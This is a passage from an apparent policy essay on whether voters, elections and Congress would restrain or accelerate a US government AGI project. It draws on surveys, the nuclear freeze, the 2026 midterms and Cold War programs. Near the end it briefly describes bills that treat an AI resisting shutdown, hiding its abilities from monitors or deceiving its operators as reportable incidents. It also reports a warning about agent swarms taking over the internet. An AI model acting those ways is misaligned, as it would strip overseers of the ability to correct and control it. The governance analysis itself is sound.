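The closest evidence on how the public would view a government AGI project comes from a survey about military AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and China, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 7, which has a midpoint of 4 (the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place).

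On average, people accepted almost all of the uses. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and in every country it was lowest for the fully autonomous system. Average support for that system fell below the midpoint only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so people within a country differed far more than countries did.

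People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues expected. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support, compared with 0.45 for each extra point of perceived benefit and 0.17 for hawkishness. The researchers suggest that some people fear AI because they think it is powerful, so they want their own country to have it. Alternatively, people who rate the risks highly may just think AI is important. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations.

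If the first explanation is right, public alarm may not slow a state program, because a government could use the same fear as its reason to hurry. However, the respondents judged particular tools, most of them under human supervision, and nobody asked them about building a general system or how fast to build one. The sharp drop in support for autonomous killing suggests that people would object most to a state program when its systems began to act without anyone's approval.

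### The nuclear freeze

American voters have tried before to slow their own government in an arms race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, in a way that each could verify. Churches, town meetings and city councils took up the idea of a freeze. In June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York for disarmament, and in polls, around 70% or more of Americans regularly supported a freeze.

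In a May 1982 New York Times/CBS News poll, 72% favored a nuclear freeze, but most opposed it if it would leave the Soviet Union with somewhat greater nuclear strength or if either side could cheat without getting caught. Mentioning China reduces support for AI limits somewhat, but in most of the surveys above it does not turn the majority against them. On this one test, the wish for caution about AI looks firmer than the wish for a freeze did, perhaps because nobody has yet seen a Chinese AI do the kind of damage a Soviet missile could.

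Wisconsin voters approved the campaign's proposal that September. Nine more states voted on it in November, and all but Arizona approved it. About 60% of those voting on the measures were in favor, well below the support found in earlier polls, and California passed its measure by only about 52% to 48%. The Reagan administration and other opponents had campaigned against the proposal, arguing that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. The measures were advisory, so the government was not required to act on them.

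In August 1982 the House rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained more than two dozen seats in the midterm elections, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Its opponents had added a condition that the freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow. The resolution asked the president to negotiate but did not itself stop any weapon. Later that month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. Some members evidently wanted to be on record for the freeze without giving up the missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October.

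The 1984 election showed that the nuclear freeze had little influence on how people voted. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate, endorsed a freeze, and Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 of the 50 states with 59% of the vote. If 70% of voters favored a freeze, at least 29% of voters must have favored it and still voted for Reagan, which is about half of his supporters. The economy was growing strongly. Reagan had also begun to talk about peace with the Soviet Union in January of that year, so some freeze supporters may have felt that he had already listened to them.

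Scholars disagree about whether public protest moved Reagan towards arms control. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), argues that protest in America and Europe pushed the administration in that direction. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), also says the protest movement helped bring Reagan's officials into negotiations in 1982. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates Reagan's change to around the start of 1984 and traces it mainly to his fear of an accidental war, after reports that a NATO exercise had alarmed Moscow. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), gives most weight to Reagan's decades-old hatred of nuclear weapons.

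These accounts are partly compatible, since a president who already disliked nuclear weapons may have found it easier to negotiate when the public wanted him to. The movement seems to have had more influence on the start of talks than on the weapons themselves. New American missiles arrived in Europe on schedule in late 1983. Congress later limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted, though disputes over its cost and where to base it also mattered. The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came in December 1987, seven years after Forsberg's appeal. Berg and Ho's hypothetical AGI project would take less than half that time.

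## What the 2026 US midterm elections changed

Americans voted on November 3, 2026, after the first national campaign in which AI was a major issue. No government AGI project was on the ballot, but the results give some evidence on whether people who tell pollsters they want caution will vote for it, and whether politicians will change course before voters force them to.

### The September call for a slowdown

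On September 12, about seven weeks before the election, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He did not think one company could solve this by slowing down alone, and he wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed.

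President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said there could be guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". A day later he called the whole thing a hoax. His adviser David Sacks told the companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. Sacks also suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. That suspicion is reasonable, but his advice ignores Amodei's point that a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

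In September the heads of the companies asked for restraint and the elected leader refused. If they had worked for him in a state program, he could have ordered them to carry on. This is a counterexample to the assumption, common among people who expect a state program to be slower, that companies want to hurry and elected leaders will restrain them.

Trump had little reason to think this would win votes, since an AP-NORC poll later that month found most adults thought AI was developing too quickly. But he cannot run again, and he may have expected voters to care more about China or the stock market. He may also have believed what he said. His administration was willing to delay deployment, at least. In June it had used export control law to block two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks, because officials feared people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

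The two parties' leaders in the House responded differently, though neither proposed anything concrete. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted to slow development. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted some safety measures without giving up America's lead over China, and asked people not to panic. Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI. By late in the campaign, voters who wanted slower AI development were only starting to have a party to choose.

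### Politicians who moved before the vote

Most of the campaign was about data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. Public opinion on them had changed quickly. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public about evenly split, with 44% in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

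*The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) reports that state leaders of both parties were offering incentives to attract data centers less than a year before the election, but that by August Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida were hurrying to join the opposition. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the vote approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, took their shifts as a sign of public resistance but admitted he had not seen their private polling (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

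As the theory of anticipated votes predicts, governors changed their positions without waiting to lose an election. The change took months, much less time than Page and Shapiro found that large shifts in opinion usually needed. But the politicians were responding to anger about electricity bills, water and farmland, so their concessions addressed those issues. Congressional Republicans proposed a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require. The bill failed to pass, and it would not have restricted how anyone used the computers.

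Trump did not change his position as his party did. In August he posted that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". He was the least responsive of the politicians discussed here and the only one with no election ahead of him. This fits the theory, though he is only one case.

### The local ballot measures

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, with candidates who had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

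The clearest results came from local ballot contests on data centers, where opponents of development won 40 of 41. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted construction or expressed opposition to it, and rejected 13 that would have made development easier. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas, Mills reports. In 2026 through November 13, voters limited development in 46 of 47 measures, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

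The votes mostly took place where opposition was already strong, so a record of 40 out of 41 does not mean that 98% of American communities would vote the same way. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) described 38 of the year's measures. Residents had put 31 of them on the ballot by petition, and people rarely collect signatures where nobody objects. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. All 38 together covered 30 of the country's more than 3,000 counties, and nine were only advisory.

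In those places, though, the preference held up in an actual vote. Unlike the nuclear freeze measures of 1982, most of these measures had legal force, and their supporters could expect to lose some construction work and tax revenue. Respondents in the AI polls seldom had to give up anything.

Their reasons are less clear. Persily thought broader worries about AI affected how people saw the data centers. In focus groups run by the pollster Brent Buchanan, people called them "soulless" places where nobody works. Some seemed to wonder whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Others may have had no opinion about AI and just disliked the noise or the cost.

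### More than half, or one percent

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), a November 6 report on the network's exit polls, found that data centers were a major factor in the election for over half of voters. Large majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having one built in their community. When Buchanan's firm Cygnal, which works for Republicans, asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%, which seems to conflict with the CBS finding.

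Both can be true because the exit poll let voters call any number of issues major factors, while Cygnal's question made them choose between issues. If 55 out of 100 voters called data centers a major factor but all 55 cared slightly more about prices, data centers would score 55% on the first question and zero on the second.

The subject also differs, since people can be angry about a data center without thinking of it as "AI". Some of that anger would count as concern about prices. Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed out that voters' main worry about data centers was higher electricity bills. In an NBC News poll that October, 3% named data centers as the country's most important issue, while the largest group named the cost of living. Someone whose power bill had gone up because of a data center could have given either answer.

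Neither figure measures how many people would have voted differently without the issue. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, according to CBS News, but many would have done so anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Other issues explain most of the Democratic victory. CBS News (2026) found that people who thought the economy was bad backed House Democrats, and that most voters again said inflation was causing them hardship. Democrats also campaigned on corruption, and the war with Iran competed for attention. Data centers were tied to both the economy and corruption. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh said voters complained that builders got tax breaks while everyone else paid more for electricity, a complaint more about cost and favoritism than the pace of AI.

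A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, publicized the poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). This means voters trusted Democrats more on data centers, but the issue may not have decided their vote, especially since Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reported that voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue.

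Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. So they wanted something done about AI even though it had hardly affected their votes. Restricting AI would please many of them, but a politician who did nothing would probably not lose many votes.

### How a small bloc can matter

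Even 1% of voters can decide a close race. Suppose that share of voters, b, switch sides because of AI, and that a proportion p of them switch towards the more cautious candidate. Each of them takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by two votes per person:

change in margin = 2 × b × (p − (1 − p))

If 1% of voters switch and they split 80 to 20 for caution, the more cautious candidate gains 0.8% of the vote and loses 0.2%. The net gain of 0.6% shifts the margin by 1.2 points, so an opponent who would have won by 50.5% to 49.5% loses by 49.9% to 50.1%.

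The 1% in this example is the share who switched parties, while Cygnal's 1% is the share who said AI drove their vote. Many people who say this would have chosen the same party anyway. If only a quarter of them switched, the shift would be 0.3 points. But Cygnal's figure probably leaves out people who switched over their electricity bills, since they would have said prices drove their vote. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.2 points, and nobody has published the data needed to tell which.

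The calculation also requires the candidates to disagree, because voters who care about data centers have no reason to switch if both candidates oppose them. That may explain why, in the campaign's advertising data, Democrats who made data centers prominent in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason magazine suggests that so many candidates had turned against data centers that running against them no longer set anyone apart. Alternatively, the ads may have been weak, since operatives in both parties told the New York Post before the election that the message was performing poorly. If Reason's explanation is right, the small bloc would still have gained a more cautious representative whichever candidate won.

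### Whether AI's supporters were more likely to lose

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argued that the lawmakers most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose their seats. Newsweek had rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time the article came out, 13 were boosters.

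That percentage means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans, which the article does not give. If nearly all House Republicans were boosters, nearly all of those who lost would be too. The table assumes 220 House Republicans, all seeking re-election, and shows how much the meaning of the percentage depends on that share.

| Boosters among all House Republicans | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost | Chance of at least 13 boosters among 15 losers picked at random |
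|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.8% | 1.8% | Under 1% |
| 70% | 8.4% | 3.0% | About 1 in 8 |
| 85% | 7.0% | 6.1% | About 3 in 5 |

Support for AI would be associated with a much higher risk of losing if half of House Republicans were boosters, but with almost no difference in risk if 85% were. Newsweek published a party average for one of its five categories, data centers, on which congressional Republicans scored 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The Republican average suggests that boosters were common among them, but the share can't be calculated from it. Even if the share were known, a fair test would have to compare boosters with other Republicans in equally competitive districts, because members with safe seats seldom lose, whatever they think of AI.

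Newsweek says that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40%. The figure reaches 60% only if it includes Darline Graham of South Carolina, who received a lot of money from pro-AI donors but whom Newsweek does not list among those with booster scores. One of the two boosters it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for the Senate, not a sitting senator.

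The AI industry's election spending is another possible test. AI super PACs spent $79 million on contests for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First (not the polling company of that name) is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

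Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, more than it spent on any other candidate in a competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, so their party probably hurt them more than their views on AI did, whether they had money from the fast side or the cautious side. Public First, on the cautious side, spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, and he then lost to a Democrat.

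Some of the larger totals in circulation are even less informative about AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning and spent $74.7 million on the losing sides. About $64 million of that was crypto money spent on Ohio's Senate race.

The June primary for a New York House seat is a better test, because both leading candidates were Democrats. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher despite the extra money. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had no serious choice between caution and speed.

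The AI industry seemed to learn that its support could be a liability. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports The Intercept's calculation that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

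### Building sites, seats and research

Local votes matter less to a government project than to private companies, which need permission from a county or town whose residents can refuse. The federal government could build on its own land. In June 2026, the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data center on public land by amending an existing right-of-way, without a public comment period or a new environmental review. In *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, written for a conservation group, Groetzinger (2026) questions whether this was legal and warns that the shortcut could later hurt the industry. A court could still stop such a project, but local voters would have no direct say.

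Voters could still affect a government AGI project through its demand for electricity. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15 on whether to ban data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more. Berg and Ho's hypothetical training run would need nearly 300 times that much power. Drawing it from the public grid could raise electricity bills far beyond the site, and people would complain to state regulators and members of Congress. The government might avoid some of this anger by building its own power plants, but that would take more time and money.

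None of the local measures limited how large a model anyone could train or how long anyone had to test it. The results therefore do not show whether voters changed the speed of research on the most capable models. Blocking a data center site affects research only if the company cannot find another, and companies still had most of the country to choose from. Any effect would begin only after the blocked data center would have opened.

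The change in Congress could affect a government AGI project more directly, because its managers would have to ask Congress for money. Members had just watched candidates of both parties campaign against data centers, and the leader of the new House majority was on record in favor of slowing down. Trump can veto bills that would restrict AI, but he cannot use a veto to fund a project if Congress has declined to.

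## Whether legislatures restrain or push

A legislature could use its powers to slow a state AGI program. But members of Congress can use the same powers to demand more money and earlier results, and they have done so before against the advice of the government's own scientists.

### What each power could do

Congress's most important power is annual funding. The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and Congress normally appropriates it for one year at a time. This power matters more for a larger program, because officials might find a few hundred million dollars for AI research in existing budgets but could not quietly find the $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project. But a president might try to pool the companies' existing chips under the Defense Production Act without a new appropriation, so refusing money would probably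 remove only about a year of that project's gain. Congress usually renews that act for a few years at a time and could let it lapse.

An authorizing law sets up a program and defines what it may do. Congress could use one to require outside testing before every launch, or to speed up the work, for example by exempting the program's power plants from environmental review.

Congress can also attach conditions to funding. In 1992, opponents of nuclear testing added a nine-month moratorium on tests to a bill that funded energy and water projects. President George H. W. Bush objected to the moratorium but signed the bill, which also paid for a giant particle accelerator in Texas. The next several presidents continued the moratorium. A similar condition could bar an AGI program from funding a larger training run until outside experts had tested its previous model.

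Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, but neither stops any work. If an administration refuses to comply, the committee can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but that department answers to the president. The committee can also sue, which is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021. An AGI project could finish its decisive training run in that time. Hearings affect the pace mainly by drawing voters' attention to something such as a dangerous test result or a Chinese lead.

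The Senate also confirms department heads and many of the officials below them. It could reject a nominee who wanted to rush the project or delay it. Presidents can bypass confirmation for a while by appointing acting officials.

### Why refusing money is easier than passing a limit

A new appropriation needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, so either chamber can block one by doing nothing. A law limiting the program needs the same agreement, and a president who wants the program will veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

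According to Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Democrats will have 56 senators in the Congress that takes office in January 2027, including two independents who sit with them. NBC News estimates that they will have 259 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. The table assumes that all the Democrats vote together against a program.

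| Aim | House votes | Senate votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new money | 218, if the House acts alone | 51, if the Senate acts alone | None |
| Pass a limit that the president signs | 218 | 60 to end debate, then 51 | 4 senators |
| Pass a limit over a veto | 290 | 67 | 11 senators and 31 representatives |

The House total could still change slightly. Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) gives the confirmed minimum. With 258 Democrats, overriding a veto would take 32 Republicans. Although this is the party's largest House majority in decades, a president could still protect a program with the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators.

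Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to override a Trump veto no longer looked inconceivable, especially on bills that return power from the president to Congress. Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution thought a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more. A dozen would be enough for an override in the Senate, but a bill that moderate might not restrict much.

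Congress's power to refuse funding also has limits. A president could veto a spending bill that left the program out and let part of the government shut down to pressure Congress. Congress can only refuse money it has not yet granted, so multiyear contracts like those the U.S.-China commission recommended would weaken this power. Congress therefore has the most power over a program before its first large appropriation, which is also when members know the least about it.

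### Waiting for someone to complain

Members also need to find out what a program is doing. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways to do this. In "police patrol" oversight, members and their staff inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the right to see information and challenge decisions, then waits for them to complain.

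McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer "fire alarm" oversight, in which they respond to complaints, to "police patrol" oversight, in which they look for problems themselves. Members on patrol spend much of their time reviewing decisions that nobody minds, while a member who answers a complaint can expect some gratitude from the voter who made it. Congress was often relying on other people to monitor agencies when critics thought it was neglecting oversight.

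Constituents can readily alert legislators to problems with data centers. People who live near one can hear it and see their electricity bills, and they have been quick to tell their representatives. But the public could not tell if a government laboratory had skipped a safety test on a model it had never released. Journalists, university researchers and advocacy groups could not tell either if officials classified the laboratory's test results.

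Contractors, military officers and the program's own scientists would know how the work was going and could still raise an alarm. Many of them would want more money for the program, so Congress would hear mostly that the work was too slow. To hear anything else, Congress would need its own inspectors, with clearances and enough technical knowledge to understand what they saw. It once had a committee of that kind for nuclear weapons.

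### The hydrogen bomb

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, with nine members from each chamber. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Other members of Congress saw little of the program and usually deferred to the committee.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some physicists, among them Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. They took their case to members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, and all eight who met that October advised against a crash program. Six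 of them thought the United States should never build the weapon, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the country to first seek a pledge from other countries not to build it. The commissioners then opposed the program by three to two.

The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, was appalled and wrote President Truman a long letter that November, arguing that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first. Another member, Senator Edwin Johnson, mentioned the secret work in a television appearance, which put more pressure on Truman to decide. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the bomb would go ahead. Scientists tested the first full-scale device in November 1952.

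Truman might well have made the same decision without McMahon. The military chiefs wanted the bomb, and Truman's main question was whether the Soviets could build one. But the committee knew more about a secret program than almost any other legislators have, and it used its position to argue for speed. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the bomb, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have followed Oppenheimer's advice without falling dangerously behind. If he was right, the committee overestimated the urgency of the race despite its access to secrets.

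### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The committee also supported a nuclear-powered bomber that would stay in the air for days. The Air Force began work on it in 1946. The shielding needed to protect the crew from the reactor made the plane too heavy to perform well, and a crash could scatter radioactive material. In 1953 Eisenhower's officials tried to cut the project back, but it survived with support from the Air Force and the committee.

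After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Representative Melvin Price of Illinois, who led the committee's work on research, urged Eisenhower to get a nuclear-powered plane into the air early. In December 1958, a trade magazine falsely reported that the Soviets were already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. Eisenhower's advisers saw little military value in a plane built only to fly first, and he refused to rush. General Electric and Pratt & Whitney kept working on rival engines in Ohio and Connecticut. When President Kennedy canceled the project in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion, no plane had ever flown on nuclear power.

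In this case, the committee's pressure kept the program funded but did not produce a useful aircraft, because money could not make the shielding light enough. An AGI program might turn money into progress more easily, since it could buy more chips. But if its main obstacle were an unsolved safety problem, an impatient Congress could end up paying for years of work on a system that nobody could responsibly use.

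### The supersonic transport

In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the US government would help industry build a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on a rival. At the end of 1966, Boeing won the competition to build the American plane, with the government paying most of the development cost.

Residents of Oklahoma City experienced one of the drawbacks, sonic booms, in 1964, when military jets flew over the city faster than sound up to eight times a day for about six months to test how people would react. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and environmental groups later joined the campaign. Economists with views as different as Milton Friedman's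 and Paul Samuelson's opposed the subsidy. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a review for the Nixon White House, testified against the plane in 1970, although the administration had kept his panel's report from the public.

That December, the Senate voted 52–41 to stop the funding. The two chambers then agreed to keep the project going until the end of March 1971. The House voted 215–204 against further money on March 18, and the Senate followed by 51–46 six days later. President Nixon wanted the plane, but he had nothing to veto.

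The House had backed the plane the year before, in a vote that did not record individual positions. In 1971, a new rule let the public see how each member voted. Some members probably changed sides because of this, although concern about the environment and the cost was also growing.

In May the House narrowly voted to revive the project. Boeing's chairman then said that restarting would cost at least $500 million, and the Senate rejected the revival 58–37. A pause of less than two months had made the project much harder to resume. A state AGI program would keep its chips during a similar pause, but its researchers could leave for private labs within weeks.

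### What differed between the cases

Senator Henry Jackson of Washington took part in both fights. As a congressman on the Joint Committee, he supported the hydrogen bomb, which went ahead. In 1971 he led the unsuccessful defense of the supersonic transport that Boeing was building in his state.

| | Hydrogen bomb | Nuclear aircraft | Supersonic transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | High | Partial | Low |
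| Rival | Soviet military | Soviet military | European and Soviet airliners |
| Local jobs | Not yet a major factor | Engine plants in two states | Thousands at Boeing and its suppliers |
| Organized opponents | Almost none outside government | Few | Residents, environmental groups, economists |
| Expert committee in favor | Yes | Yes | No comparable committee |
| Outcome | Truman approved it | A later president canceled it | Congress ended it |

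Opponents of the supersonic transport had two advantages that Oppenheimer's panel lacked. They could make their case in public, and no single committee of enthusiasts spoke for Congress on the subject. A foreign bomb also frightens people more than a foreign airliner, but that doesn't fully explain the difference in outcome. Jobs don't explain it, because the supersonic transport had more of them at stake and still lost. Three cases are too few to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

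A state AGI program could have features of both. It would have a military rival and probably much secrecy, which would encourage Congress to push. It would also need data centers, which many people dislike and opponents have already organized against. If Congress set up an expert committee to supervise the program, the members most eager to join would probably be those who most wanted the program to succeed, as happened with atomic energy. Leaving oversight to several committees would make them less likely to become a lobby for the program, but fewer members would understand the work.

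### The new majority's plans

The Congress that takes office in January looks more likely to restrain AI than to push it. Democrats plan bills to require independent testing of advanced AI, clarify when companies are liable for harm and protect households from the electricity costs of data centers, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts intends to lead on testing and liability. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver AI rules.

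The outgoing Congress showed little urgency. In September, some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). The same month, the Senate blocked a bill by the Republican John Kennedy that would have made developers install an emergency shutdown (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, thinks both parties have a habit of giving way to the industry's money and its warnings about national security, and she expects the companies to try to win Democrats back (Haven, 2026, *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*).

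Before the election, Trump threatened to "veto everything" if his party lost Congress, according to *Trump says he'll become 'Mr. Veto' if Democrats win midterms* (Sanders, 2026). He was talking about Democratic bills in general, not AI in particular, and he added that the two sides would probably make deals after a month or two of vetoes. The morning after the election, Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) that Congress would pass a strong law within months, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He suggested that Trump might even sign it, since the companies' resistance was fading and the public was paying more attention. That seems optimistic, given how often Trump has dismissed mandatory rules. The more likely route is the one that worked in 1992, adding rules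 to a bill that must pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could do this with AI rules.

Congress can open investigations without the president's signature. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's forecast, predicts that the new majority will examine the Pentagon's use of AI in military planning, the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China, the work of the government's own AI testing center and companies' safety practices. If a government AGI project grew within the Pentagon, an inquiry there could lead to routine inspection. The inquiry into chip sales might instead add pressure to speed up, because members who accuse the administration of helping China catch up are also making a case for moving faster.

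The White House has plans to work around Congress. Sanders reports that senior officials spent months studying what Trump could do on his own and how to defend it in court. A president with two years left might do a lot before judges ruled on it.

### Bills written with companies in mind

Three bills show how Congress has approached the most capable AI systems. Unless they pass first, all three will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

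The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require large AI businesses to be able to shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and businesses that refused would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Serious incidents would include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

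The bill covers only organizations that offer a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and it exempts non-commercial use. It apparently would not cover a government program that kept its models for its own use. Even if Congress closed that gap, a cabinet secretary would hold the power to order a shutdown, and a president who wanted to continue the program could tell the secretary not to use it.

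Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would work more like a warning system for Congress. Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky would have seven days to report certain events, such as a model deceiving its operators, a theft of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), or a model showing that it could greatly speed up AI research. If the danger was imminent or continuing, the department would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The reports would not be public.

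This would partly make up for outsiders' inability to see the work, because insiders would have to raise the alarm themselves. Congress would also learn about the self-accelerating research that Aschenbrenner expects, possibly in time to respond. But the bill does not specify whether a federal agency counts as a developer. If agencies do count, one department would be reporting another's failures to Congress while both answered to the same president. The bill also limits how officials can use the reports to regulate the developer, so the reports would have less effect on the project's pace.

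The bill that deals most directly with superintelligence is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would have the Energy Department test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not release such a system without taking part in the testing program, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they broke the rule. They could still train and use it internally if they gave the department the information it requested.

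This bill would require the Energy Department to propose options for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". It would not take over any company or authorize anyone else to do so, though people sometimes mention it as a plan to nationalize AI. The secretary would send Congress a wider plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. In the bill, nationalization is a possible way to control a dangerous technology, whereas the U.S.-China commission wanted a government program to win a race. The department already runs the Genesis Mission, so officials writing these options might be tempted to recommend a larger role for themselves.

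### A board that could refuse

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a researcher on the Pivotal Fellowship, assumes that the government has taken direct control of AGI development and proposes a check on the project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to approve or forbid both the training of a large model at a new level of computing power and the use of a finished model inside the project for particular kinds of research.

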